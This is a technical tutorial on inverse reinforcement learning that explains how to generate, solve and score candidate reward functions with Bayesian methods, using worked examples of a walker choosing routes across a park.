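# Candidate reward functions in inverse reinforcement learning: how to generate them, solve them and reason over them

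## Inferring what an agent wants from what it does

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. Suppose a woman wants to walk from a park gate to a café on the far side of a lawn. The straight line across the grass is shorter, but she walks round by the pavement. Her detour is evidence about her preferences, though it is not obvious which ones. She may hate wet shoes or like the shade along the pavement, or she may have no view about grass and not have been paying attention.

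One direct way is to write down several sets of preferences the person might have, work out how she would walk under each, and see which ones fit the route she took. IRL turns this into a calculation by expressing each set of preferences as a reward function, a rule that gives every state of the world a number.

*Activity Forecasting* (Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues, 2012) gives a closely related example from video. It used 92 videos of two scenes to learn how features such as grass, pavement, sidewalks and parked cars affect where people walk. Many pedestrians in the training videos had kept to the sidewalk, so the trained model forecast that others would too, even where a diagonal across the car park was shorter and faster.

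### Rewards, policies and values

Most work on IRL describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. It also has a reward function R and a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action.

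We can model the park with five states: the gate, the lawn, two stretches of pavement and the café. At the gate the woman has two actions. Crossing the lawn gets her to the café in two moves, and going round along both stretches of pavement gets her there in three. Every move succeeds, and the walk ends at the café.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each action. The value of a policy from a given state is the expected discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

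R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Discounting makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 at the café is worth 8.1 at the gate if the woman crosses the lawn (0.9² × 10) and 7.29 if she takes the pavement (0.9³ × 10). If nothing else in the park matters to her, she should cross the lawn.

To compare single actions, the theory uses the optimal Q-value, written Q∗(s, a). This is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The Bellman optimality equation ties the Q-values of neighbouring states together:

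Q∗(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) maxₐ′ Q∗(s′, a′)

R(s) is the reward in the present state. The sum runs over every state s′ to which the action might lead, weighting each by its probability. The maximum is the value of the best action in s′, which is the most reward the agent can expect from there on. The factor γ shrinks that amount because it comes one step later. If rewards depend on actions as well as states, R(s, a) replaces R(s). Because Q∗ appears on both sides, a program typically starts from rough guesses, computes the right-hand side, puts the results back in and repeats until the values barely change. In each state, an optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q-value.

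In the park example, the equation is easy to solve by hand, working back from the café. Suppose the woman's reward for stepping on the lawn is −2. Crossing is then worth 0.9 × (−2 + 0.9 × 10) = 6.3, which is less than the 7.29 for going round, so the detour is optimal. The two routes are equally good when the reward for stepping on the lawn is −0.9. Computing optimal behaviour from a known reward is called the forward problem.

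### The inverse problem

Russell (1998) named the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. He defined the task as determining the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs if needed, and a model of the environment if one is available. Control theorists had worked on essentially the same problem, under the name inverse optimal control, since Rudolf Kalman's work of 1964.

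*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) frames the question in terms of MDPs. The learner knows everything about the process except the reward, which it must recover from optimal behaviour. The paper covers the case where the learner knows the agent's whole policy and the more realistic case where it has only a finite set of observed trajectories (sequences of states and actions).

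Copying the policy directly would be simpler, and is enough for some purposes, but a policy depends on its surroundings. "Go round at the gate" is no help once workmen have closed the pavement, whereas a learner that knows what the woman cares about can compute a new route. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives this as a main reason for inferring the reward, since even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless while the reward still applies.

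Ng and Russell saw an immediate difficulty in inferring rewards from behaviour, which is that a reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Every sum of rewards is then zero, so every action in every state has a Q-value of zero. Going round the lawn, crossing it, and pacing up and down at the gate for ever are all optimal under this reward.

The algebra shows why no amount of observation removes this solution. Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, set out Ng and Russell's exact condition for a reward to make a given policy optimal. Treat R as a list of numbers, one per state. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent follows the observed policy, and Pₐ the matrix when it takes some other action a instead. The values of the observed policy satisfy V = R + γPV, and solving for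 V gives V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when no single departure from it leads to better states on average:

(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

The inequality must hold in every state. Observing the agent in more states adds inequalities of this form, but R multiplies the whole left-hand side of each, so R = 0 satisfies all of them.

An optimality test can therefore never narrow the candidates to a single reward. Excluding the zero reward, the most extreme case, would not help much, because substantively different rewards can also make the same actions optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit Russell's 1998 paper with the observation that the reward stays undetermined even given perfect information about optimal behaviour.

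### Bayes' rule over a finite set

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir gave an example with four states in which at least three reasonable kinds of reward, each placing its high value on a different state, explain the same policy. They argued that an IRL problem of this kind does not contain enough information for a single answer, so the answer should be a probability distribution over rewards.

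The simplest version starts from a finite list of candidate rewards R₁, …, Rₙ, which together make up the hypothesis space. Each candidate gets a prior probability P(Rᵢ), which expresses how plausible it is before the learner has seen anything. After the learner observes behaviour D, Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

P(Rᵢ | D) = P(D | Rᵢ) P(Rᵢ) / Σⱼ P(D | Rⱼ) P(Rⱼ)

P(D | Rᵢ) is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with reward Rᵢ would have behaved as observed. If the agent's policy stays the same over time, the likelihood is a product with one factor for each observed choice. The transition probabilities are the same under every candidate, so they cancel between the numerator and denominator. With a finite list of candidates, the denominator is a sum. Ramachandran and Amir allowed a continuous range of rewards, for which the corresponding quantity is hard to compute, so they approximated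 the posterior by sampling.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe inferring preferences as inverting a model of decision-making. The model predicts an agent's choices from its preferences, so applying Bayes' rule to it gives the probable preferences behind observed choices.

Here are four candidates for the woman in the park, each with a prior of one quarter. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume she always takes the better route and tosses a fair coin when the two are equally good.

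| Candidate reward | Q∗ of crossing | Q∗ of going round | Chance of going round | Posterior after one walk round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café 10, nothing else | 8.1 | 7.29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Café 10, lawn −2 | 6.3 | 7.29 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Café 10, each stretch of pavement +1 | 8.1 | 9.0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Zero everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The zero reward now becomes less probable each time the woman walks round the grass. It makes every route optimal, so under it she would choose a route as if by tossing a coin. After ten such walks its probability is about one in two thousand. The second and third candidates remain equally probable however often she walks, because disliking grass and liking pavement lead to the same choice at this gate. Only a different prior or a different setting could separate them.

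If we assume that the woman always chooses perfectly, one walk round the lawn rules out the first candidate for good, even if she was distracted. Most Bayesian methods avoid this by using softmax (or Boltzmann) choice, in which better actions are exponentially more likely but none is impossible.

The calculation behind the table has four steps, and they are the same in much larger problems:

1. Generate the candidate rewards and give each a prior probability.
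2. Solve the forward problem for each candidate, to find its optimal Q-values or policy.
3. Compare the result with the observed behaviour, to find how probable that behaviour is under each candidate.
4. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and repeat the comparison as new behaviour comes in.

Solving the candidate rewards usually takes most of the computing time. People make most of the substantive decisions when they generate the candidates, because a reward left off the list gets zero probability whatever the agent does.

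### Fitting a single reward instead

Many IRL methods instead search for a single reward by optimisation. Arora and Doshi describe a template that many of these methods share. The learner starts with some reward, solves the MDP, measures how far the resulting behaviour is from the demonstrations, adjusts the reward to shrink the difference, and repeats until the match is good enough. The reward is usually a weighted sum of features, and the learner adjusts the weights. A feature is a measured property of a state, such as whether it is grass, and its weight is how much the reward rises or falls with it.

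These methods need a rule for choosing among rewards that fit. Maximum margin methods choose the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the most. Ng and Russell's version adds up, over all states, the gap between the observed action and the next best one, and subtracts a penalty for large rewards. In the park example, the candidate that assigns −2 to the lawn has a gap of 0.99, against 0.90 for the one that rewards pavement. The penalty is the same for both, so the rule selects the lawn candidate. Had that candidate assigned −1.5 instead, its gap would have been 0.54, and with a small penalty the rule would have selected the pavement candidate. The woman's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the rule is choosing between rewards that her behaviour can't distinguish.

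Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum entropy IRL, which starts from the average amount of each feature along the demonstrated paths. Among the probability distributions over paths that match those averages, it selects the one with the highest entropy, which adds the fewest assumptions beyond the match. Kitani and colleagues trained their pedestrian model this way, adjusting 40 weights until the average features of the model's paths matched those of the real ones. The result is a distribution over paths, but it comes from a single set of weights and therefore a single reward.

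One reward may be enough to reproduce behaviour. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) addresses learning from demonstrations of tasks such as driving, where it is hard to write down how the aims trade off. Its method can match the expert's feature averages without finding the expert's reward. Single-reward methods have also been applied much more widely than Bayesian ones. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) lists robotics, autonomous driving and worldwide route-finding in Google Maps among their uses, while most earlier Bayesian methods could handle only finite problems or continuous ones with a few dimensions.

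### Why alignment researchers want a distribution

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people want, have their own reason to care about the rewards that a single best guess leaves out. Bajgar and colleagues start from three principles that Stuart Russell proposed in 2019. An AI system's only objective should be to realise human preferences, it should begin uncertain about those preferences, and human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. Bayesian IRL fits these principles closely because the prior expresses the initial uncertainty and the posterior expresses what remains after the system has watched people act.

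A single best guess hides that remaining ambiguity, which can do harm when circumstances change. Suppose the council paves over the lawn, and a robot now has to choose the woman's route for her. If she disliked grass, the robot should take her straight across, which scores 8.1 against 7.29 for going round. If she liked the old pavement, it should still go round, which scores 9.0 against 8.1 for going across. A robot that had settled on either explanation would act on it with no way to detect that the evidence supported the other equally well.

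A learner can sometimes make the same decision from the average reward as from the whole distribution. Ramachandran and Amir proved that a learner can minimize its expected loss by averaging the candidate rewards, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and acting optimally for that average. With the posterior after one walk, going round is worth 6.52 under the average reward and crossing is worth 6.48, so the robot would go round.

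The spread of the distribution matters when the learner is meant to guard against bad outcomes as well as do well on average, or when it can gather more evidence before it acts. Bajgar and colleagues use the spread to choose cautious policies and to pick the situations in which the next demonstration would be most informative. In the park example, observing one walk after the paving would be enough to infer the woman's preference. If she crosses, she disliked the grass, and if she goes round, she liked the pavement.

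## Building a finite set of candidate rewards

Four hand-written candidates were enough for one choice in one park. Larger problems need thousands or millions of candidates, too many to write by hand, so researchers choose a formula with a few adjustable numbers and vary them to generate the candidates.

### Linear rewards

The usual formula is a weighted sum of features:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

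Here φ(s) lists the k features of state s, and w lists their weights. Once the designer has chosen the features, a candidate reward is a list of k numbers. The park needs three features, one each for grass, pavement and the café. Each feature equals 1 in the places it describes and 0 elsewhere. The candidate that gave the café 10 and the grass −2 becomes w = (−2, 0, 10), and the candidate that rewarded pavement becomes w = (0, 1, 10).

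The value of a policy is then a weighted sum too, with the same weights, as Abbeel and Ng showed:

value of π = w·μ(π), where μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, which are the discounted amounts of each feature the agent can expect to meet. They depend on where the policy leads, not on the weights. Crossing the lawn has feature expectations (0.9, 0, 0.81), because the woman reaches the grass after one move and the café after two. Going round has (0, 1.71, 0.729), where the two stretches of pavement contribute 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. The dot product with the weights (−2, 0, 10) is 6.3 for crossing and 7.29 for going round, the same values as before.

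### Fixing the scale

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number c multiplies the value of every policy by c. The ranking of policies stays the same, so the optimal policy does too. In the park, (−2, 0, 10) and (−0.2, 0, 1) describe the same preferences.

The learner can therefore fix the scale in advance. Abbeel and Ng require the absolute values of the weights to sum to at most 1. *Goal completion*, a forum post on learning human goals, requires them to sum to exactly 1, so that the same preferences do not appear at several scales. The scale matters again under softmax choice, because doubling every weight affects the agent's behaviour in the same way as doubling beta.

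Normalising can make important weights very small. In the post's example, a rocket carries passengers to a space station. Each turn has a reward of −1, which a docking bonus of 1 cancels once the rocket docks. An acceleration of 2 has a penalty of 10 because it makes some passengers uncomfortable, and an acceleration of 3 has a penalty of 1,000 because it kills some of them. The absolute weights add up to 1,012, so after normalising, the weight on deaths is about −0.99 and the weight on docking is about 0.001. If the learner then rounds to the nearest hundredth, the docking bonus and the penalty per turn both become zero, and the reward no longer gives the rocket a reason to move.

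### A grid over the weights

The most systematic way to get a finite set is to give each weight a fixed list of values and take every combination. With m values for each of k weights, there are mᵏ candidates. Five weights with five values each give 5⁵ = 3,125 candidates, while 21 values each give 21⁵ = 4,084,101.

Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, built such a grid for a ground robot in a simulated village with grass, asphalt and mud. They recommend at least as many values as features, so that every terrain can have a different weight. To make water ten times worse than grass, a designer needs more values or unevenly spaced ones. Uneven spacing would also help with the rocket.

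Ellis and colleagues used a grid of weights instead of a continuous range because a small number of candidates already performed well and took less computation. The grid also made it easy to see which weights were still uncertain after the demonstrations. To find the probability that mud has a particular weight, the learner adds up the posterior probabilities of all the candidates with that weight. If a terrain's weight is still highly uncertain after training, for instance because the demonstrator never encountered that terrain, the method assigns the terrain the lowest weight on the grid. In two of three test scenarios, the robot avoided the dangerous terrain completely.

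Removing candidates that differ only in scale shrinks a grid only slightly. If the five values are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, the 3,125 candidates include the zero reward and 242 that are exact doubles of others. Removing these leaves 2,882. With 21 values, the same step removes about 4% of the candidates.

### How fine the grid must be

The agent's true weights will rarely lie exactly on a grid point. We can use Abbeel and Ng's formula for the value of a policy to calculate how large a loss in value this can cause.

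Call the true weights w and the nearest grid point w′. Let π be the optimal policy for w, and π′ the optimal policy for w′. A robot that acts on w′ follows π′, so by the true weights it loses w·μ(π) − w·μ(π′). Adding and subtracting the same terms splits the loss into three parts:

(w − w′)·μ(π) + w′·(μ(π) − μ(π′)) + (w′ − w)·μ(π′)

The middle part is never positive, because no policy does better than π′ under w′. For the outer parts, suppose every feature lies between −1 and 1. Its discounted sum is then at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) in size. Write ‖w − w′‖₁ for the sum of the absolute differences between the weights. Each outer part is at most ‖w − w′‖₁/(1 − γ), which gives

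loss ≤ 2‖w − w′‖₁/(1 − γ)

With five weights between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the reward in any state is between −5 and 5, so policy values are between −50 and 50. If the grid spacing is 0.5, each weight is at most 0.25 from a grid point, so the five differences add up to at most 1.25 and the loss is at most 25.

| Spacing | Values per weight | Candidates | Largest possible loss by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
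| 0.5 | 5 | 3,125 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 21 | 4,084,101 | 5 |
| 0.02 | 101 | about 10.5 billion | 1 |

The guaranteed loss, as a share of the whole range of values, is half the spacing, regardless of the number of features or the discount factor. But halving the guaranteed loss takes roughly 32 times as many candidates with five features and roughly a thousand times as many with ten.

These figures are worst cases. A robot would lose 25 only if every true weight lay midway between grid points and the two policies differed as much as possible on every feature. In the park, the grid point nearest to the true weights (−0.2, 0, 1) is (0, 0, 1) when the spacing is 0.5. A robot that acted on (0, 0, 1) would cross the lawn and get a true value of 0.63 instead of 0.729. This loss of about 0.1 is well below the bound of 4.

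The bound also does not determine which candidate the learner will come to believe. In the park, the nearest grid point predicts that the woman crosses the lawn, so her detour counts as evidence against it. The candidate (−0.5, 0, 1) does predict the detour, although it overstates her dislike of grass. The overstatement does no harm until the park changes. If workmen lengthened the pavement route to five moves, she would prefer to cross (0.63 against 0.59), but a robot that had settled on −0.5 would still send her round.

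### Random draws from a prior

A grid of weight values is impractical when there are many features. Abbeel and Ng divided a 128 by 128 map into 64 square regions and used one feature per region. A grid with only two values per weight would hold 2⁶⁴ candidates, about 18 billion billion. They drew the weights at random instead. Each weight had a 90% chance of being zero and was otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. They then rescaled the weights to add up to 1. They used this method to create the true rewards for their experiments, but a learner could use it equally well to generate candidates.

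Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build their hypothesis space by drawing a large finite sample of rewards according to a prior density ρ over a continuous space. They give each sampled reward a prior probability proportional to its density. If the draws come from ρ itself, this counts the density twice, because rewards with higher density already appear more often in the sample. Equal probabilities would approximate ρ better. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) similarly interprets a finite set of reward models as independent draws from a prior over a continuous space. Reweighting the draws by their likelihoods then approximates a Bayesian update over the whole space.

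With random draws, the designer can choose any number of candidates and concentrate them where the prior is high. When the prior is uniform, however, random drawing needs nearly as many candidates as a grid. Suppose the designer wants at least one candidate within 0.25 of the truth on each of five weights, which the grid of 3,125 guarantees. A uniform draw between −1 and 1 lands that close on any one weight a quarter of the time, provided the true weight is not near the edge, and on all five about once in 1,024 draws. A 95% chance of getting at least one such candidate therefore takes about 3,070 draws.

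Melo and Lopes also remove duplicates. If two rewards have the same set of optimal actions in every state, the method can drop one and add its prior probability to the other. This loses nothing as long as the environment stays the same. In the park, it would merge the candidate that penalizes grass with the one that rewards pavement. The learner would then no longer have both explanations to compare after the council paved the lawn.

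The learner does not need to list every candidate before it starts. In Ramachandran and Amir's method, each state has its own reward, so ten states with five possible values each give 9,765,625 candidates, and their experiments went up to 1,000 states. Their algorithm starts at a random point on the grid of candidates and repeatedly proposes a move to a neighbouring point, which it accepts or rejects based on the posterior probabilities of the two points. Over a long run, it spends more time at the more probable rewards and never visits most of the grid.

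### One candidate for each possible goal

If the designer expects the agent to be heading for a particular place, the set can contain one candidate per state, with a positive reward in that state and zero in all others. Its size equals the number of states, so it grows far more slowly than a grid of weights.

*Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) uses candidates of this kind, called subgoals. A single subgoal is too simple to explain most demonstrations, so the method divides each demonstration into parts and infers a subgoal for each. The number of subgoals can grow with the data. Using several subgoals lets the method handle tasks in which the agent finishes where it began, which a single fixed goal cannot explain.

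Michini and How shortened the list further by giving a prior probability only to states that the demonstrator had visited. They assumed that the demonstrator eventually reached every subgoal, though not necessarily by the best route. In their experiments, the restriction did no harm compared with other IRL algorithms and greatly reduced computation.

For the woman in the park, the method would leave four candidates, because she never stepped on the lawn. If the café were her only goal, she would have crossed the grass. The method could explain her detour as a trip to a subgoal on the pavement and then to the café. This reproduces her route, but none of the candidates has a negative reward, so the set cannot represent a dislike of wet grass.

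### Where the features come from

In most studies, a designer who knows the task chooses the features. Abbeel and Ng suggested that features for driving might include whether the car has just hit another car and whether it is in the middle lane. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim (2013) predicted the routes of San Francisco taxi drivers over 20,531 road segments. They started from the type of road, its speed limit and number of lanes, whether it was one-way, and how sharp a turn the driver had to make to enter it.

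A feature also has to vary in the environment where the learner watches the agent. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) used a linear reward with 16 features that described the colours of nearby objects on a small map. One of its simulated experts liked blue objects and disliked red ones, but the randomly generated map contained nothing blue, so the expert's behaviour showed only that it avoided red.

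#### Combinations of simpler features

Weighted sums cannot express some ordinary preferences. One of Choi and Kim's simulated drivers goes as fast as possible, except near police vehicles. Suppose one feature equals 1 when the car is fast and another equals 1 when police are near. On an empty road, the driver prefers fast to slow, so the weight on speed must be positive. Near police, the driver prefers slow to fast. The police feature adds the same amount at either speed, so the weight on speed would have to be negative. No pair of weights satisfies both conditions. A third feature for "fast and near police" solves the problem. With weights of +1 on speed and −2 on the combination, speeding near police scores one less than driving slowly there.

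Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) automated the search for such combinations in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm takes a large collection of component features and uses logical "and" to combine those relevant to the demonstrated behaviour. They tested it on a simulated highway with many irrelevant features. Its learned policy mispredicted a law-abiding driver's actions 22.9% of the time, against 27.0% for a maximum margin method with a linear reward, 38.6% for Abbeel and Ng's method and 42.7% for a random policy. The differences in average speed were larger. The expert averaged 2.41 and the algorithm 2.31, while the maximum margin method and Abbeel and Ng's method, both linear, averaged about 1.06.

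Each component can appear in a combination as it is, appear negated, or be absent, so M components give up to 3ᴹ combinations. Choi and Kim's highway problem had 31 components, which give up to about 618 trillion combinations. Choi and Kim gave higher prior probability to rewards that use few components, and inferred the combinations and their weights together.

They tested their method on a map of coloured objects where the true reward was +1 near objects of both colour 1 and colour 2, −2 near colour 1 without colour 2, and 0 elsewhere. Their method found four combinations, while Levine and colleagues' algorithm produced 21. Two of the four matched the true conditions exactly, with weights of 8.61 and −11.53. A third added −7.29 to the penalty wherever an object of colour 3 was within nine cells, although colour 3 had no effect on the true reward. The total penalty there was −18.82, about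 2.2 times the bonus, compared with a true ratio of 2. The overall scale was far from the original, but this does not affect the optimal policy.

#### Features from the demonstrations

Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli (2017) derive reward features from the expert's behaviour in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, because they regard a badly chosen feature space as a critical weakness of IRL. Their algorithm first fits a policy with adjustable parameters to the demonstrations. If the expert is optimal, no small change to those parameters can increase the expected reward, so the gradient of the expected reward (its rate of change with each parameter) must be zero. This condition is linear in the Q-values, so its solutions form a linear space. The algorithm computes a set of basis functions whose weighted sums produce every solution, then transforms these functions into reward features.

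Every weighting of these features meets the zero-gradient condition, and the algorithm finds the features without solving a forward problem. An optimal policy must meet this condition, but so does a policy that is worse than all its neighbours. Metelli and colleagues therefore add a second test and choose the reward that most heavily penalises departures from the expert's policy, which leaves them with one reward. A grid over their features would rarely be practical, because in a finite MDP the space of solutions has at least as many dimensions as there are states, however detailed the model of the policy.

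#### Non-linear rewards

A learner can also replace the weighted sum with almost any smooth function of the features, rather than build combinations of them. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, did this with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. States with similar features therefore tend to have similar rewards. The method also learns how relevant each feature is, so differences in an irrelevant feature soon stop affecting the reward.

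On maps of coloured objects like Choi and Kim's, the Gaussian process needed 16 or more example paths to consistently find rewards that led to behaviour as good as the true reward did, even as the researchers added irrelevant colours. In Choi and Kim's own comparison, their method did about as well as the Gaussian process on optimal demonstrations, better on noisy ones and slightly worse on the highway. Another advantage of their method is that people can read its rewards as logical formulas.

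A Gaussian process covers infinitely many reward functions, and Levine and colleagues searched it for the most probable one. A learner that needs a finite set could instead draw functions from the process at random, just as it would draw weights.

### What a prior adds

Two learners with the same list of candidate rewards can reach different conclusions if they start with different prior probabilities. Ramachandran and Amir matched several priors to kinds of task. They defined these priors for the rewards of individual states, but most also work for weights.

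| Prior | Where the probability lies | Suitable task |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Equally on all rewards between −Rmax and Rmax | One about which the designer knows nothing in advance |
| Laplace or Gaussian | Mostly near zero | One in which few states matter |
| Beta | Mostly near the bottom and the top of the range | One in which the agent plans a way to a goal |
| Ising | On rewards that fit together in neighbouring states | One whose states have many facts in common, such as an adventure game |

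The Laplace prior gives a reward r a probability proportional to exp(−|r|/2σ), where σ sets how quickly the probability falls as |r| grows. On the five-value grid with 2σ = 0.5, each weight has a probability of about 0.50 of being 0, 0.18 of being 0.5 and 0.07 of being 1. A candidate with all five weights at 1 is about 3,000 times less probable than one with a single weight at 1 and the rest at 0. Under a uniform prior, the two would be equally probable.

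Such a prior can favour one candidate over another when both fit the behaviour equally well. The woman's detour fits both (−2, 0, 10), which penalises grass, and (0, 1, 10), which rewards pavement. Their absolute weights add up to 12 and 11 respectively, so a Laplace prior with 2σ = 1 makes the second candidate 2.7 times as probable as the first. This ratio reflects the designer's preference for small weights and adds no evidence about the woman.

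Methods that choose a single reward often include a preference of this kind too. Ramachandran and Amir proved that when the expert's policy is optimal and the learner knows all of it, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior, which corresponds to the algorithm's penalty for large rewards.

Ramachandran and Amir proposed the Beta prior for planning tasks, where they expected most states to have low rewards and a few to have high ones. Their formula places about 41% of the probability in the lowest and highest tenths of the range combined. But it is symmetric, so a high reward is as likely as a low one. A designer who believes goals are rare would need a version skewed toward low rewards.

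The Ising prior comes from the physics of magnets, where neighbouring atoms tend to line up. Ramachandran and Amir used it for adventure games in which a player explores a dungeon. A state of the game records many separate facts, such as whether the player has a key and whether a door is locked, and two states are neighbours if they differ in one fact. Their rewards are likely to be related, since a locked door no longer matters once the player has the treasure. The prior's formula is

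P(R) ∝ exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s))

The first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states and the second over all states. A negative J makes neighbours more likely to have rewards of the same sign, and H shifts all rewards up or down. In the experiments, this prior recovered the rewards significantly better than a uniform or a Gaussian prior did.

Designers can also use a prior to remove candidates. A candidate with the same weight for every terrain makes any demonstration look optimal, much as the zero reward does. Ellis and colleagues therefore gave such candidates a prior probability of zero and divided the probability equally among the rest. A designer who knows which terrains the demonstrator prefers instead uses a prior that favours higher weights for those terrains.

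### What the set leaves out

No amount of evidence can raise a prior probability of zero. Ellis and colleagues deliberately assigned zero to some rewards, but most zeros result from how the designer built the set and are easier to overlook. A grid assigns zero to every weight outside its range or between its points, and a random sample assigns zero to every reward that was not drawn. Michini and How's choice of subgoals assigns zero to any goal that the agent tried and failed to reach.

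A continuous prior covers the rewards between grid points, and a Gaussian process also allows rewards that are not weighted sums of the features. Both still assign zero probability to any reward that depends on something the features do not measure. For example, the woman may be walking on the pavement because it is shady. If the only features are grass, pavement and the café, no candidate can include shade, and the closest one rewards walking on pavement. That candidate predicts the same detour on a cloudy day, when she may well cross the lawn.

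## Scoring candidates against observed behaviour

Once the designer has a list of candidates, the learner needs a way to compare each one with what the agent did. Suppose a walker can reach a café in 4 steps by crossing 2 cells of grass, or in 6 steps without touching any. Each step has a reward of −1, with no discounting. The designer does not know how much the walker minds grass, and lists four candidate weights per cell of grass: 0, −1, −3 and −5. The short route has a total reward of −4 plus twice the grass weight, and the long route has −6 under every candidate.

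Each step always has a reward of −1, so the grass weights can be measured in steps. A walker with a grass weight of −3 would take up to three extra steps to avoid one cell of grass.

### Strict elimination

The simplest test is to solve each candidate for its optimal policy and drop the candidate as soon as the agent acts suboptimally under it. If the walker takes the long route, the test rules out the weight of 0, under which she should have crossed. It keeps −1, which makes the two routes equally good, as well as −3 and −5.

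A single mistake by the walker can make this test reject the true weight. Suppose the true weight is −3, and in eleven walks she goes round ten times and crosses once because she is on the phone. The ten detours eliminate 0, and the single crossing eliminates −3 and −5. Only −1 remains, so the learner wrongly concludes with certainty that the weight is −1. If the designer had not listed −1, no candidate would remain.

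More data makes the test more likely to eliminate the true reward function. If she slips on one walk in fifty, the test has a 64% chance of eliminating it within fifty walks.

Economists who estimate preferences from sequences of choices face the same problem. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an optimal policy generally picks a single action in each state. Different people in the same observed state often choose differently, and a model of perfect choice cannot explain that. Some IRL methods still assume optimal behaviour, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists among the usual assumptions, along with softmax choice and a related rule, maximum causal entropy. This assumption is safe when the agent is a program that has solved its decision problem exactly.

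### The softmax likelihood

Softmax choice replaces the yes-or-no test with a probability:

P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ∗(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(βQ∗(s, a′))

The numerator grows exponentially with the action's Q-value, and the denominator makes the probabilities of all the actions in state s add up to 1. The ratio of any two actions' probabilities is exp(β × the difference in their Q-values). With β = 1, an action is 2.7 times as likely as one whose Q-value is lower by 1, and 55 times as likely as one whose Q-value is lower by 4, so large mistakes are less likely than small ones.

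Ramachandran and Amir used this formula because it is easy to work with and fits two assumptions about the agent. They assumed that the agent tries to maximise its reward and does not, for example, take random actions to explore. They also assumed that its policy is stationary, meaning it does not change over time or in response to earlier events. Given the reward, each choice is then independent of the others, so the learner multiplies the probabilities of the observed choices and applies Bayes' rule as before.

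The calculation must keep the softmax denominators because they differ between candidates. In the grass example, the numerator for the long route is exp(−6β) whatever she thinks of grass, so a learner that compared only numerators would learn nothing from a detour. The denominator also includes the value of the short route, which does depend on what she thinks of grass. Ramachandran and Amir's formula for the posterior gathers the denominators into one constant, as if they were equal for every reward, while Bajgar and colleagues write them out in full.

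The exponential form can also be derived from the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey, in which the agent makes no mistakes. Each action carries an extra reward that she can see and the observer cannot, such as a friend waving from the far side of the lawn, and she takes the action with the highest Q-value plus extra reward. If the extras are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with scale σ, her choices follow the softmax formula with β = 1/σ. The Q-values in these models differ slightly from Q∗ because they include the extras she will meet later, but the two converge as σ approaches zero.

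*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the formula from satisficing, in which people settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose the observer knows only how far the agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible. Of all the ways of choosing that produce this shortfall, softmax choice has the highest entropy, so it adds no further assumption about the agent. A larger shortfall means a smaller β.

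Neither derivation shows that people really choose this way, but the Bayesian method does not require that they do. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a designer can use a different model of choice, which gives a different likelihood.

### One walk, worked in full

The walker takes the long route once. We set β = 1, give each candidate a prior of one quarter, and treat her decision as a single choice between whole routes, so each route's total reward replaces its Q-value.

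With a grass weight of −3, the short route has a total of −4 + 2 × (−3) = −10 and the long route has −6. The probability of the long route is therefore

exp(−6) / (exp(−6) + exp(−10)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4)) = 0.982

The same calculation applies to the other candidates. The four priors are equal and cancel, so each candidate's posterior is its likelihood divided by 2.601, the sum of the four likelihoods.

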